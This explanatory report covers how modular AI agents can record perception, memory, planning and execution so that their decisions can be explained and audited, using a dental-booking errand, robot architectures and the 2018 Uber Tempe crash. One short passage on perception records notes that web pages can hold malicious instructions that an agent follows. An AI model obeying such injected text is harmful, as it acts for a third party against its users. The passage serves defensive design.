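# Modular AI Agents and the Explanations Their Modules Provide

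## What a modular agent is and what its records should explain

An AI agent is a software system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts to reach a goal. A modular agent divides this work among separate parts. One takes in information, another plans, and others carry out actions and send messages. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Such agents repair software, operate websites and run IT systems, often over many steps. When one deletes the wrong file or pays the wrong invoice, somebody has to find out why, and the final result alone rarely shows the cause. A modular design can help because each part can record what it received and what it passed on.

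### Once round the agent loop

Suppose that on Monday a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's dental appointment to an afternoon later in the week. The agent observes by reading the request, the user's calendar and the dentist's page of open slots. It then interprets what it has read. Wednesday and Thursday at 15:00 are open and the calendar is empty on both days, but according to a stored note the user teaches on Wednesdays, so the agent concludes that Thursday is the only option. It plans to book the new slot before cancelling the old one, so that the user still has an appointment if the booking fails. It acts by sending the booking request, receives a confirmation number, and sends the cancellation. Then it reports the new time to the user. Even this small task takes several turns of the loop, because every reply from the website is a new observation and a refused booking would send the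 agent back to planning.

Commercial coding agents follow the same cycle. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a model that evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's Codex as the logic that connects the user, the model and the tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists three phases (gather context, take action, verify results) but says they "blend together", so a builder who wants a separate record for each phase has to define the boundaries between them.

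A *module* is a part of an agent with its own task and defined inputs and outputs. An *interface* is the boundary between two modules and the format of what passes across it. The dental errand needs five modules.

| Module | Takes in | Gives out | In the dental errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Raw input from users, tools or screens | An observation that other modules can use | A list of open slots, read from the web page |
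| Memory | New observations, earlier reasoning, results of earlier actions | The stored facts that matter for this step | The note about teaching on Wednesdays |
| Planning | The observation and the contents of memory | A next step or a sequence of steps | Book Thursday, then cancel Tuesday |
| Execution | A step of the plan | A call to a tool, and the tool's result | The booking request and the confirmation number |
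| Communication | Results, questions, tasks to pass on | A message to the user or to another agent | "Your appointment is now on Thursday at 15:00" |

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) presents the first four rows as a chain of functions. Perception turns the state of the environment into a partial observation. A memory update combines that observation with the previous reasoning and with feedback from the last action. The LLM then writes a plan from the memory and the observation, and the agent draws its action from a distribution that depends on the plan and the memory. This last link is an assumption about the design. In a real agent, the written plan may have little influence on the action, and only a test can show how much it has.

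A *modular agent* keeps perception, planning, execution and communication in separate modules whose interfaces a builder can record. In a *monolithic agent*, one model goes from observation to action with no defined interface in between. One LLM can serve as several modules if the surrounding program calls it separately for each task, so the difference does not depend on the number of neural networks. A monolithic agent on the dental errand would leave a booking request and a confirmation number but no separate plan or list of slots, so an investigator could not tell whether it had misread the page or chosen badly.

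### Trajectories, traces and decision trails

The sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is the agent's *trajectory*. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, o_t, \ldots, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes (a tool call, for instance) and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, give the rule that moves a run from one step to the next:

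$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Update}(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action given the current state, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. In the dental errand, $s_0$ contains the user's request, $a_0$ is the call that opens the calendar, and $o_0$ is the list of entries the calendar returns. The update adds those entries to the state, and the agent uses them to choose $a_1$. In this report, lowercase $s_t$ is what the agent has available, including its working memory and any documents it has retrieved. Arunkumar and colleagues instead use capital $S_t$ for the state of the environment, which the agent never sees in full, and $M_t$ for the agent's memory.

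Under this rule, an observation can influence an action only through the state. If the program shortens the conversation history after step 3 and drops the calendar entries, the agent chooses its next action without them, even though a list of past observations still includes them. A record of actions and observations alone therefore cannot establish what the agent knew when it acted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word *harness* for all the code that runs between calls to the model. This code assembles the prompt, runs the tools, compacts the history, and reads and writes memory. According to the paper, the harness is where audit evidence is produced or lost.

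A *trace* is the stored log of a trajectory. A *signal* is anything a module records that helps to explain a decision, such as a slot that perception extracted, a step of the plan, or the reply from the booking page. A *decision trail* links the signals of all modules so that a reader can follow a decision from input to effect. The links are harder to record than the signals, because an ordinary trace lists what each step did but not what it relied on. The trail for the dental errand would connect the booking request to the plan step behind it, and that plan step to the slot list, the calendar and the note about Wednesdays.

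### Explaining a run instead of a prediction

Most methods for explaining AI were developed for systems that make one prediction at a time, $y = f(x)$. Chaduvula and colleagues use the example of a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. *Feature attribution*, the usual method, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, so the explanation might be that "software" and "developer" pushed the advertisement into the IT class. This is a sensible way to explain a single prediction.

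An agent's users and builders want to know what information the agent had, why it chose one action over the others available, and at which step a run went wrong. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that attribution at one step can identify the features behind an action without clarifying how the action serves the agent's long-term goal or how the agent plans to deal with the consequences. They separate three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions and the factors that led to it, the algorithm that makes the decisions, and the agent's model of the environment. Module records mainly help explain the sequence, and perception and memory records also help explain the agent's model of the environment. Interface records cannot explain how the LLM computes its output internally.

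Errors are also hard to trace when they become visible only several steps after they occur. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception error at step $t$ that constrains the reasoning at $t+2$, influences the choice of tool at $t+4$ and produces a visible failure only at $t+7$. If the perception module in the dental errand misreads a date, the plan can be sensible given that date, and the first sign of the error is a message from the booking page. Someone who explains only the failed request will wrongly blame execution.

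Attribution methods can score modules instead of words, but the scores are useless for finding a fault when the modules only work together. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scores a feature by the average change it makes when added to every combination of the other features. Five modules have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and Zhu and colleagues object that most of them are undefined or certain to fail, since a planner with no perception has nothing to plan from. The Shapley values on which SHAP is based do exist for such modules. But if a task succeeds only when all five are present, each module receives exactly one fifth of the credit, so a developer can't tell from the scores which one broke.

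Recent work instead scores the contents of the run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) frames attribution as ranking the components of a trajectory, including user messages, tool interactions, memory and system instructions, by their contribution to a given behaviour. In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call for explanations that cover which tools a system used and how the results causally influenced it. Both approaches require a record of these components. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to build traceability into the module boundaries and to instrument planning, memory and tool calls.

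### A log, an explanation, and whether to believe it

If a user asks why the agent picked Thursday, the log of the run contains the material for an answer, along with timestamps, call identifiers and other details irrelevant to the question. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) say in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that raw traces are often too long and complex for people to inspect easily, especially without technical training. They first reduce a trace to the events that may change the information available to the agent, and they separate what the agent emitted from what the environment returned. That separation is worth copying because the words "Wednesday is free" are evidence about the calendar if they come from the calendar's reply. If they appear only in the agent's own notes, they show only that the model wrote them.

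An explanation uses part of such material to answer somebody's question. It is *plausible* if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it can seem so whether or not it reflects how the model reached its output. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what produced the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, crediting Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). An agent's tools and memory help produce its behaviour, along with the model.

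A convincing explanation can hide the real cause of a decision. Suppose the note about Wednesdays is a year old and the user no longer teaches. "Thursday was the first free afternoon" sounds plausible but is unfaithful, and also false. "A stored note ruled out Wednesday" is faithful, and it exposes the mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong decision. It also cites evidence that people often find a model's account of itself persuasive even when the model's prediction is wrong.

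A model's explanations of its own answers are worth keeping because they carry real information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether such explanations help other models predict that behaviour. They improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but even for the best-performing models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Predictive value is also only a proxy for faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on several proxies that make different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

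An agent's account of its behavior can at least be checked against its trace. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the accompanying action, tool output and state update, and showing where "said" and "done" disagree. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating the agent's own narrative as a claim to test. Agreement with the trace is still a weaker property than faithfulness to the actual cause. Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" to mean faithful to the trace, but if the trace omits the old note that caused an action, an account can match every line of the trace and still miss the cause.

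### Auditability, auditing and accountability

Records also have to serve people who had no part in the run and may not trust those who did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email on an operator's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained details that should have stayed private. The goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. This requires *auditability*, which means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what it did. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing and judging.

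Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Auditability alone is not enough, since even excellent records achieve nothing if nobody with the authority to act on them reads them. A long log does not necessarily make a system auditable either. In another of their examples, the log notes that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor cannot tell what the agent asked for or received. In the leaked email example, missing details like these could determine what the auditor concludes.

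### Three readers

A *developer* reads a decision trail to learn what failed, where and why, and then repair the agent. The useful answer is specific to one run and one module, such as "memory supplied an outdated note at step 2". Operators, who run the agent day to day, want similar information and also need to know whether a recovery restored a safe state.

The *user* is the person affected by the result. Raza and colleagues list the user's questions as "Why did I get this result?", "How did the agent arrive at it?" and "What does it mean for me?" Someone with a dental appointment on the wrong day wants to know about the old note and how to correct it, and doesn't need call identifiers.

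An *auditor* asks what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Auditors need reproducible evidence whose origin they can verify, because the developer's claims are part of what they are checking. Regulators and affected third parties, whom Raza and colleagues list separately, need incident records and information about how the system behaves across many people.

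Raza and colleagues propose to serve all of them from one shared trace, with a plain summary for the user, debugging detail for the developer and signed records for the auditor. A shared trace matters because separately written accounts of the same run can become inconsistent. According to Vineis and colleagues, existing tools for analysing traces mainly support debugging, monitoring and failure analysis, so they currently serve mostly the developer.

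## Ways to divide an agent into modules

The contents of a decision trail depend on where the boundaries between modules lie, because a builder can record separately only what crosses them. Designers have drawn these boundaries in very different places since the 1980s. Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to room 12. Its usual route runs through corridor A, but a cleaning cart blocks the way, so the robot turns into corridor B. Four designs could all produce this turn, and each would leave a different record of it.

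### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent keeps its beliefs (information about the world), desires (objectives) and intentions (chosen course of action) in three separate data structures. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the main loop. An event ("cart in corridor A") arrives in a queue. An option generator reads the queue and returns a list of options, such as waiting or taking corridor B. A deliberator selects among them and adds its selection to the intentions. The agent then performs the next intended action, collects new events, and drops the desires and intentions it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

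The builder can log the events, options, selected options and actions. In the simplified version that Rao and Georgeff recommend for practical systems, the options come from a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it (its invocation condition) and the situation in which the agent may use it (its precondition). A log entry could then give a reason more compactly than most other designs allow: plan "detour", trigger "cart in corridor A", precondition "corridor B open".

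An intention can last much longer than the step that produced it. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one agent computed the landing order. The agent kept to its schedule until it believed that all aircraft had landed in that order, or that the next aircraft could no longer meet its assigned time. A change in the wind did not by itself make it recalculate. A robot with the same policy might stay in corridor B after the cart has gone. To explain why the robot stayed, the log must include the step at which it adopted the intention and the condition for dropping it.

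The loop's choices are hard to record completely because its event queue and three data structures are global, so any procedure can read them. The call to the deliberator passes only the options, but the choice may depend on a belief about corridor B that the options don't mention. A complete record of the choice therefore needs a copy of the beliefs at that moment. Some explainable BDI agents keep such a copy. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a log of all the agent's earlier mental states and actions, from which the agent selects beliefs and goals when someone asks for an explanation.

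### Layers, and Brooks's objection to sense-plan-act

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a robot's controller into sensing, planning and execution. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this *sense-plan-act* design as a one-way flow in which sensor data become a world model, the planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and the execution system turns the plan into actions. The design suits record-keeping because the world model and the plan are explicit objects.

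Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that a builder needs a version of every piece before such a robot can run. Changing a piece later also means changing its neighbours, unless its interfaces stay the same. Brooks divided the controller by behaviour instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders around, and the third explores by heading for places that look reachable. A higher layer takes control by replacing messages inside a lower one, which otherwise keeps running. Brooks called this a *subsumption* architecture.

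Brooks's robot could turn into corridor B without representing that a cart blocks corridor A. One module treats every obstacle the sonar detects as a repulsive force and adds up the forces. A second module combines the total with the heading towards the goal. When the two nearly cancel, the second module issues no heading and the robot stops. After a few idle seconds, a third module starts a scan for a free corridor, and the robot sets off again. Brooks observed this sequence when sonar errors had placed a goal behind a wall, and a cart could have a similar effect.

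A log can record forces, headings, idle signals and candidate corridors. It would show that the robot looked for a new corridor because it was idle, but the reader would have to work out that the cart made it idle. The log also has to record messages at the receiving end of each connection, because Brooks's modules send messages without acknowledgement and messages quite often get lost.

Subsumption produced fast robots that avoided collisions, but Gat reports that their capabilities soon stopped improving. The most impressive, Herbert, was designed to fetch soda cans from offices, though there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley that found the architecture "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers interfered with the internal functions of lower ones, so even a small change to a lower layer could force a redesign of the whole controller,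 which is much the same complaint Brooks had made about sense-plan-act.

At least three groups independently developed a hybrid. Its *controller* runs fast feedback loops such as following a wall. A *sequencer* chooses which loop to run and sets its parameters, using a memory of past events. A *deliberator* does slow work such as route planning. In the parcel example, the controller signals that it cannot continue, the sequencer requests another route from the deliberator, the deliberator returns "via B", and the sequencer starts corridor-following with B as the parameter. The builder can log each of these messages, and readers can understand them.

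Each plan in that log needs two timestamps, one for the request to the deliberator and one for the answer. The robot can change behaviour several times between the two, so a route that arrives at 10:05 may be based on the state of the corridors at 10:03. Builders of hybrids also sometimes put a function in a different module from the one their design called for. Alfred, a robot that delivered coffee through a maze at a 1993 contest, handled collisions in its controller. Gat would ideally have put that response in the sequencer, but the robot had to back up at once to relieve stress on its drive. The sequencer's log would therefore not show why the robot backed up.

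### A single ReAct loop

*ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting, is a simple and common design for LLM agents. The model follows the usual agent loop but writes some reasoning before each tool call. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) prints the prompts of ReAct agents built with DSPy, a programming library in which a module is an instruction with named input and output fields. Each ReAct step takes an objective and the trajectory so far, and outputs the next thought, a tool name and the tool's arguments. For the parcel, the thought might be "A cart blocks corridor A, so I will take B", the tool "drive" and the argument "corridor B".

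In a ReAct loop, the same model call produces both the thought and the action, although they resemble the outputs of a separate planner and executor. The model chooses a tool with the whole trajectory and its latest thought in context, so no interface separates thought from action. The only real boundary is between the model and its tools, where a builder can record the exact prompt, the tool call and the result. A ReAct loop is therefore close to a monolithic agent that also writes reasoning text.

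The trajectory field is one growing text that mixes observations, earlier thoughts and tool results. A builder who wants to tell these apart later should store them separately before the harness joins them. The harness in *Testing the Planning Claims* also logs the exact messages of every model call, so there is a record of what the model received even if the harness assembled it badly.

### A planner, a router and an executor

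A *plan-and-act* agent separates planning from execution. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a planner that proposes a plan with explicit constraints and success criteria, and an executor that carries it out under stricter tool permissions. A *router* can send each step to a suitable tool. For the parcel, the plan might be "take corridor B, arrive before 10:00, finish when somebody scans the parcel at room 12". The router picks the navigation tool over the messaging tool, and the executor proposes a call to the navigation tool. A person can approve or reject the plan before the robot moves.

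Xu's general scheme for an agent step adds one more boundary, between proposing an action and executing it. In slightly simpler notation than Xu's:

$$p_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t = V(p_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ proposes an action $p_t$ from the observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memory $m_t$. A set of verifiers $V$ checks the proposal, and the agent then executes an action $a_t$. Suppose the policy first proposed taking a parcel through corridor C, and a verifier rejected this because parcels may not pass through the clinic there. A log that stores only $a_t$ would omit both the rejected proposal and the rule that blocked it.

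### Why the surveys list different modules

General schemes for agents predate language models. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, repeatedly proposes operators, selects one and applies it to the contents of its working memory. CoALA (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) applies ideas from such cognitive architectures to language agents. According to *Agentao* (2026), CoALA organises agents around modular memory components, structured action spaces and generalised decision-making procedures.

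Current surveys broadly agree on the agent loop but divide it into different modules. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, list three: perception, reasoning and action. Molinari and Ciravegna (2025), in *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI*, list four: profiling (which sets the agent's role), memory, planning and action. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, use the same four, whereas *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, list five: perception, cognition, planning, execution and memory. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) cites a six-module scheme that includes reflection and learning. Lists can also differ within a single survey. The abstract by Arunkumar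 and colleagues divides agents into perception, brain, planning, action, tool use and collaboration, while a formula later in the paper has perception, memory, tools and profiling.

Some of these differences are only in naming, but the position of memory changes what a log contains. Calvanese and colleagues place memory inside the reasoning module. In the dental errand, an agent built that way could retrieve the outdated note about Wednesdays without anything crossing an interface, so a log of the module boundaries would show the calendar going in and the Thursday booking coming out, but not the note. In Donta and colleagues' design, the planner queries a separate memory, so the builder can log both the query and the note it returns.

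Perception raises a similar problem when it has no module of its own. Molinari and Ciravegna, for example, treat it as a stage of processing. If one model call both reads the booking page and plans the appointment, the log has the same gap as a monolithic agent's. Designers also often group communication with action, as Rahman and colleagues do with the reporting of results. A message to the user is then logged as just another action, and an auditor who wants to know what the agent told people has to filter the log for messages.

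*Reflection* refers to at least two different operations. The reflection module in *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) revises a decision before the agent executes it. Reasoning produces a decision $r_t$, reflection turns it into $\hat{r}_t$, and a log can keep both. Molinari and Ciravegna treat reflection as part of memory, where it condenses past experience into general insights. Its output is a memory entry, which may be many steps old by the time it affects a decision. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) puts self-reflection under reasoning and planning, where only the final plan leaves the module unless the builder also stores the drafts.

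Two agents that both have a "planning module" may therefore leave quite different evidence. An auditor should ask for a list of the objects that cross each module boundary rather than rely on the modules' names.

### Code, a separate model, or the same model again

How a builder implements a module affects how independent it is and what its output means. For example, a module that checks whether a corridor is clear might be ordinary code that compares a sonar reading with a threshold. "Clear" then means only that the reading exceeded the threshold. The builder can test this code without the rest of the agent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the LLM's. The output can still be false even when the code works correctly. Gat notes that an obstacle may reflect sonar away from the sensor like a mirror, so the code may output "clear" in front of a wall.

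A separate model could detect carts in a camera image. Xu describes agents in which an LLM plans while specialised tools handle text recognition, object detection and layout parsing, so people can inspect these tools' results before the agent acts on them. "Clear" means the detector found no cart, and its training examples determine what counts as a cart. The builder can measure the detector's error rate on labelled images. Separate weights make shared mistakes less likely, although two models trained on similar data may still fail on the same image.

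The easiest way to add a module is to call the same LLM with another prompt. In DSPy, for example, the system message contains the module's instruction and a description of its fields, and the user message contains the inputs for that call. Each module has separate information, because the model receives only what the builder puts into that call, but all the modules share the same weights. If the model misinterprets a door sign while planning, it may well make the same mistake when prompted to check the plan. Agreement between those two calls is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is right than agreement between the planner and a piece of code. Updating the model also changes every module at once.

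The meaning of the output is also least well defined here. A field named "corridor_clear" specifies what the model should write, but it doesn't guarantee that the model examined the corridor. Shared prompt text is another source of dependence between modules. Molinari and Ciravegna point out that an agent's profile, the description of its role, can affect what it remembers and how it plans. If every prompt includes the same profile, the profile is an input to every module, and the log should record which version was used.

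### Judging a proposed boundary

Whether to divide an agent at all is a separate decision. Once a builder has a possible boundary between modules in mind, they can ask four questions to judge how useful a record made there will be.

1. Is the output typed? The builder should write down the fields and their permitted values and have the program reject anything else. A single free-text field passes formally, but it rules nothing out.
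2. Can somebody check the output alone? This takes an *oracle*, a test that says whether one module's output was correct, independently of the final result. For a list of appointment slots, the web page can serve. A plan is harder, because a program can confirm that corridor B is open but not always that B was the best choice.
3. Can the builder replace the module? Another implementation with the same interface should run without changes to its neighbours.
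4. Does everything the next module uses pass through the interface? The builder should list every input of the receiving module, including prompts, files, databases and global variables, and compare the list with what the interface carries.

Even when a module passes the third question, its contribution can depend on the rest of the agent. Chen and colleagues built AgentSpec so that every module receives and emits a typed object and can be replaced without changes elsewhere. They tested combinations of modules on DeliveryBench, a simulated delivery job scored by hourly profit. With GPT-5 mini as the model and ReAct as the reasoning module, replacing a basic memory module with MemoryBank raised the profit from 8.54 to 30.67. With a much smaller model, the same replacement raised it from 0.00 to 2.90. After the small model was trained on the task with reinforcement learning, however, the replacement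 lowered its profit from 5.62 to 4.03. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained model may rely on the input format it had in training. A good result for a memory module in one agent is therefore poor evidence of how the same module will perform in another.

The fourth question is the easiest to answer incorrectly in a written description. Chen and colleagues write reflection as $\hat{r}_t = \mathcal{F}(r_t)$, a function of the decision alone, but when discussing their results they say it re-evaluates actions against feedback on the state and recent failures. Unless $r_t$ includes that information, a log of $r_t$ and $\hat{r}_t$ omits part of what the module used.

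In a plan-and-act agent, the planner and executor can be two LLM calls. Suppose the planner passes the executor its plan and its whole context: the user's messages, the map, all tool results and its own reasoning text. The plan is typed, with fields for the route, the deadline and the success criterion. A program can check the route against the map and the deadline against the clock, which answers much of the second question. But it is already doubtful that the planner can be replaced, because a new one could produce an identical plan with different reasoning text, and the executor might then act differently.

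The design fails the fourth question. Suppose the user mentioned early on that the lift in corridor B is out of order. The planner overlooked the remark and chose B, but the executor took it into account and drove through corridor C. The interface log shows a plan for B followed by a drive through C, with no record of why they differ. The log is more misleading if the executor drives through B, because the plan and action match even though the executor may have worked out the route from the map and never used the plan. The planner would then have no effect on the route, and it would take an intervention to find this out.

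One fix is to give the executor only the plan and a few named fields, including one for constraints such as the broken lift. The record then covers everything the planner passed on. But the executor can no longer make up for anything the planner left out, so if the planner omitted the broken lift, the robot would drive to it.

The builder can instead keep the shared context, declare all of it to be the interface, and log the exact messages. That record is complete, but it doesn't show a reader which of several thousand words affected the route. According to Brooks, when an interface becomes almost as complex as the components it connects, either the interface or the division needs rethinking. Until the builder rethinks one of them, an auditor should treat the planner and the executor as one module and the plan as a signal from inside it.

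## Recording what the agent perceived and remembered

An agent plans from what its perception and memory modules supply, so a decision trail has to start with their records. In the dental errand, "Thursday at 15:00 is open" is the perception module's interpretation of a web page that the booking site returned. If the slot turns out to be taken, the page may have been out of date, or the module may have misread an accurate page. A builder would fix an outdated page by reloading it before each booking, and a misreading by repairing the extraction. To tell which of these happened, an auditor needs both the page the site returned and the slot the module extracted from it.

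### The perception record

Arunkumar and colleagues write perception as a function $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$ and add that $O_t \subset S_t$, so the observation is a part of the environment's true state. Read literally, this means an observation can be incomplete but never false. Yet their own survey lists a web agent, SeeAct, that hallucinates screen coordinates for small buttons. For record-keeping it helps to split perception into two steps:

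$$x_t = \text{Sense}(S_t), \qquad o_t = \text{Interpret}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the raw input, such as a screenshot or sonar data, and $o_t$ is the observation that the other modules receive. An observation can be false because a bad sensor or an outdated source made $x_t$ misrepresent the world, or because the agent misinterpreted $x_t$. An auditor who has records of both can check whether $o_t$ represents $x_t$ correctly, and a perception oracle can automate this check. If it does but the observation is still false, the fault lies in the raw input.

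| Field | Entry for the dental errand |
|---|---|
| Raw input | Saved copy of the booking page, with its hash |
| Times | Page fetched at 09:14:02, read at 09:14:05 |
| Interpretation | Open slots: Wednesday 15:00, Thursday 15:00 |
| Confidence | 0.97 for "Thursday 15:00", with the method that produced the number |
| Rejected alternatives | "Thursday 13:00", 0.02 |
| Source and trust | Dentist's website: trusted for opening times, not for instructions |
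| Omissions | Patient reviews and page footer removed before the model call |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It takes almost no space and exposes no private data in readable form, but it can only confirm that a copy matches the original. If nobody keeps a copy, the hash can't be used to check the reading.

The record should include the time of capture because a screen can change between the capture and the decision. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose keyboard tool reported success before the operating system had redrawn the screen. The next screenshot still showed the old state, and the agent based its plan on that state.

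The trust field matters because, as Arunkumar and colleagues warn, a web page can contain malicious instructions that an agent then follows. If the record marks the page as a source of facts only, an auditor can see that the agent should not have followed instructions from it.

The record should list any text the harness cut from the model's input, because omissions are easy to overlook. An LLM accepts a limited number of *tokens*, the word fragments in which it processes text. One browser agent that Shao and colleagues examined could send more than 530,000 tokens of page text to a model with a limit of 128,000. The harness would have to cut about three quarters of such a page to make it fit.

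### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the system's data. The software was modular, with a perception module that classified each object and predicted its path, and a motion planner that used the prediction.

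According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. The system generally assigned an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as static. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its tracking history.

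| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None reported |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser sensor) | Static | None reported |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None reported |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None reported |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | None reported |
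| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None reported |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None reported |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

A continuous record of the pedestrian's positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner therefore received data showing either a stationary object outside the SUV's path or one travelling along the next lane, neither of which would have required evasive action.

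Lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had persisted long enough for the system to use some history, but it still predicted travel along the lane. NTSB also notes that the system never identified her as a pedestrian and could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

The planner was also at fault, though someone who read only the labels would blame perception alone. At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the system's limit allowed. Uber had designed the system to withhold braking for one second in such emergencies because the company feared false alarms. After that second, braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the force of an impact.

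The records let investigators rule out the possibility that the sensors had missed the pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Video alone would have given a different impression, because even a raw recording shows only what one sensor captured. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, and NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the fleet-monitoring camera's footage.

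Keeping the sensor data also let Uber later simulate the crash with software from September 2018, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber reported that the new version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is Uber's own result, and because the new software contained many changes, it doesn't show how much retaining the tracking history alone would have helped.

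The published record does not show why the classifier chose "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". It contains no confidence values or rejected labels, so it doesn't show whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second. NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label partly to the absence of a crosswalk. But it also says the system could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it continually classified someone as a pedestrian, so the crosswalk rule better explains why the system predicted the wrong path than why it chose the wrong label. The data were also insufficient to determine whether the planned slowdown began before the operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

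Even a perfect perception record would not have covered the operator's behavior or Uber's management of risk. Evidence about the operator came from an inward-facing camera, which showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and from phone records, which showed that she was streaming a video. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

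### Misread screens and missed clicks

Software agents have similar problems with screens. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that operate graphical interfaces, and 26.3% of them began in observation. One desktop agent's tool always gave the model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. This is a sensor fault, so improving how the model reads its input would not fix it. The percentage is a share of confirmed defects in the code and doesn't measure how often agents fail in use.

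*Grounding* is the step that links an intended target, such as the "Send" button, to a place on the screen. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, separate grounding errors from misread screens. An agent has misread the screen if it believes a closed menu is open, and has made a grounding error if it intends the right menu item but clicks slightly beside it. Because the click coordinates can be equally wrong in both cases, Choi and colleagues call an error a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning text names the correct target. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the reasoning text is faithful.

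A builder can reduce that dependence by having the perception module output the intended element and its coordinates as separate fields. A program can then check whether the coordinates fall inside the element. *Tactile* (2026) criticizes ordinary screenshot-based agents for merging the decisions about which object to use, which action to perform, and what would confirm success. It adds that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled or selected, so the record should include that information where the operating system provides it.

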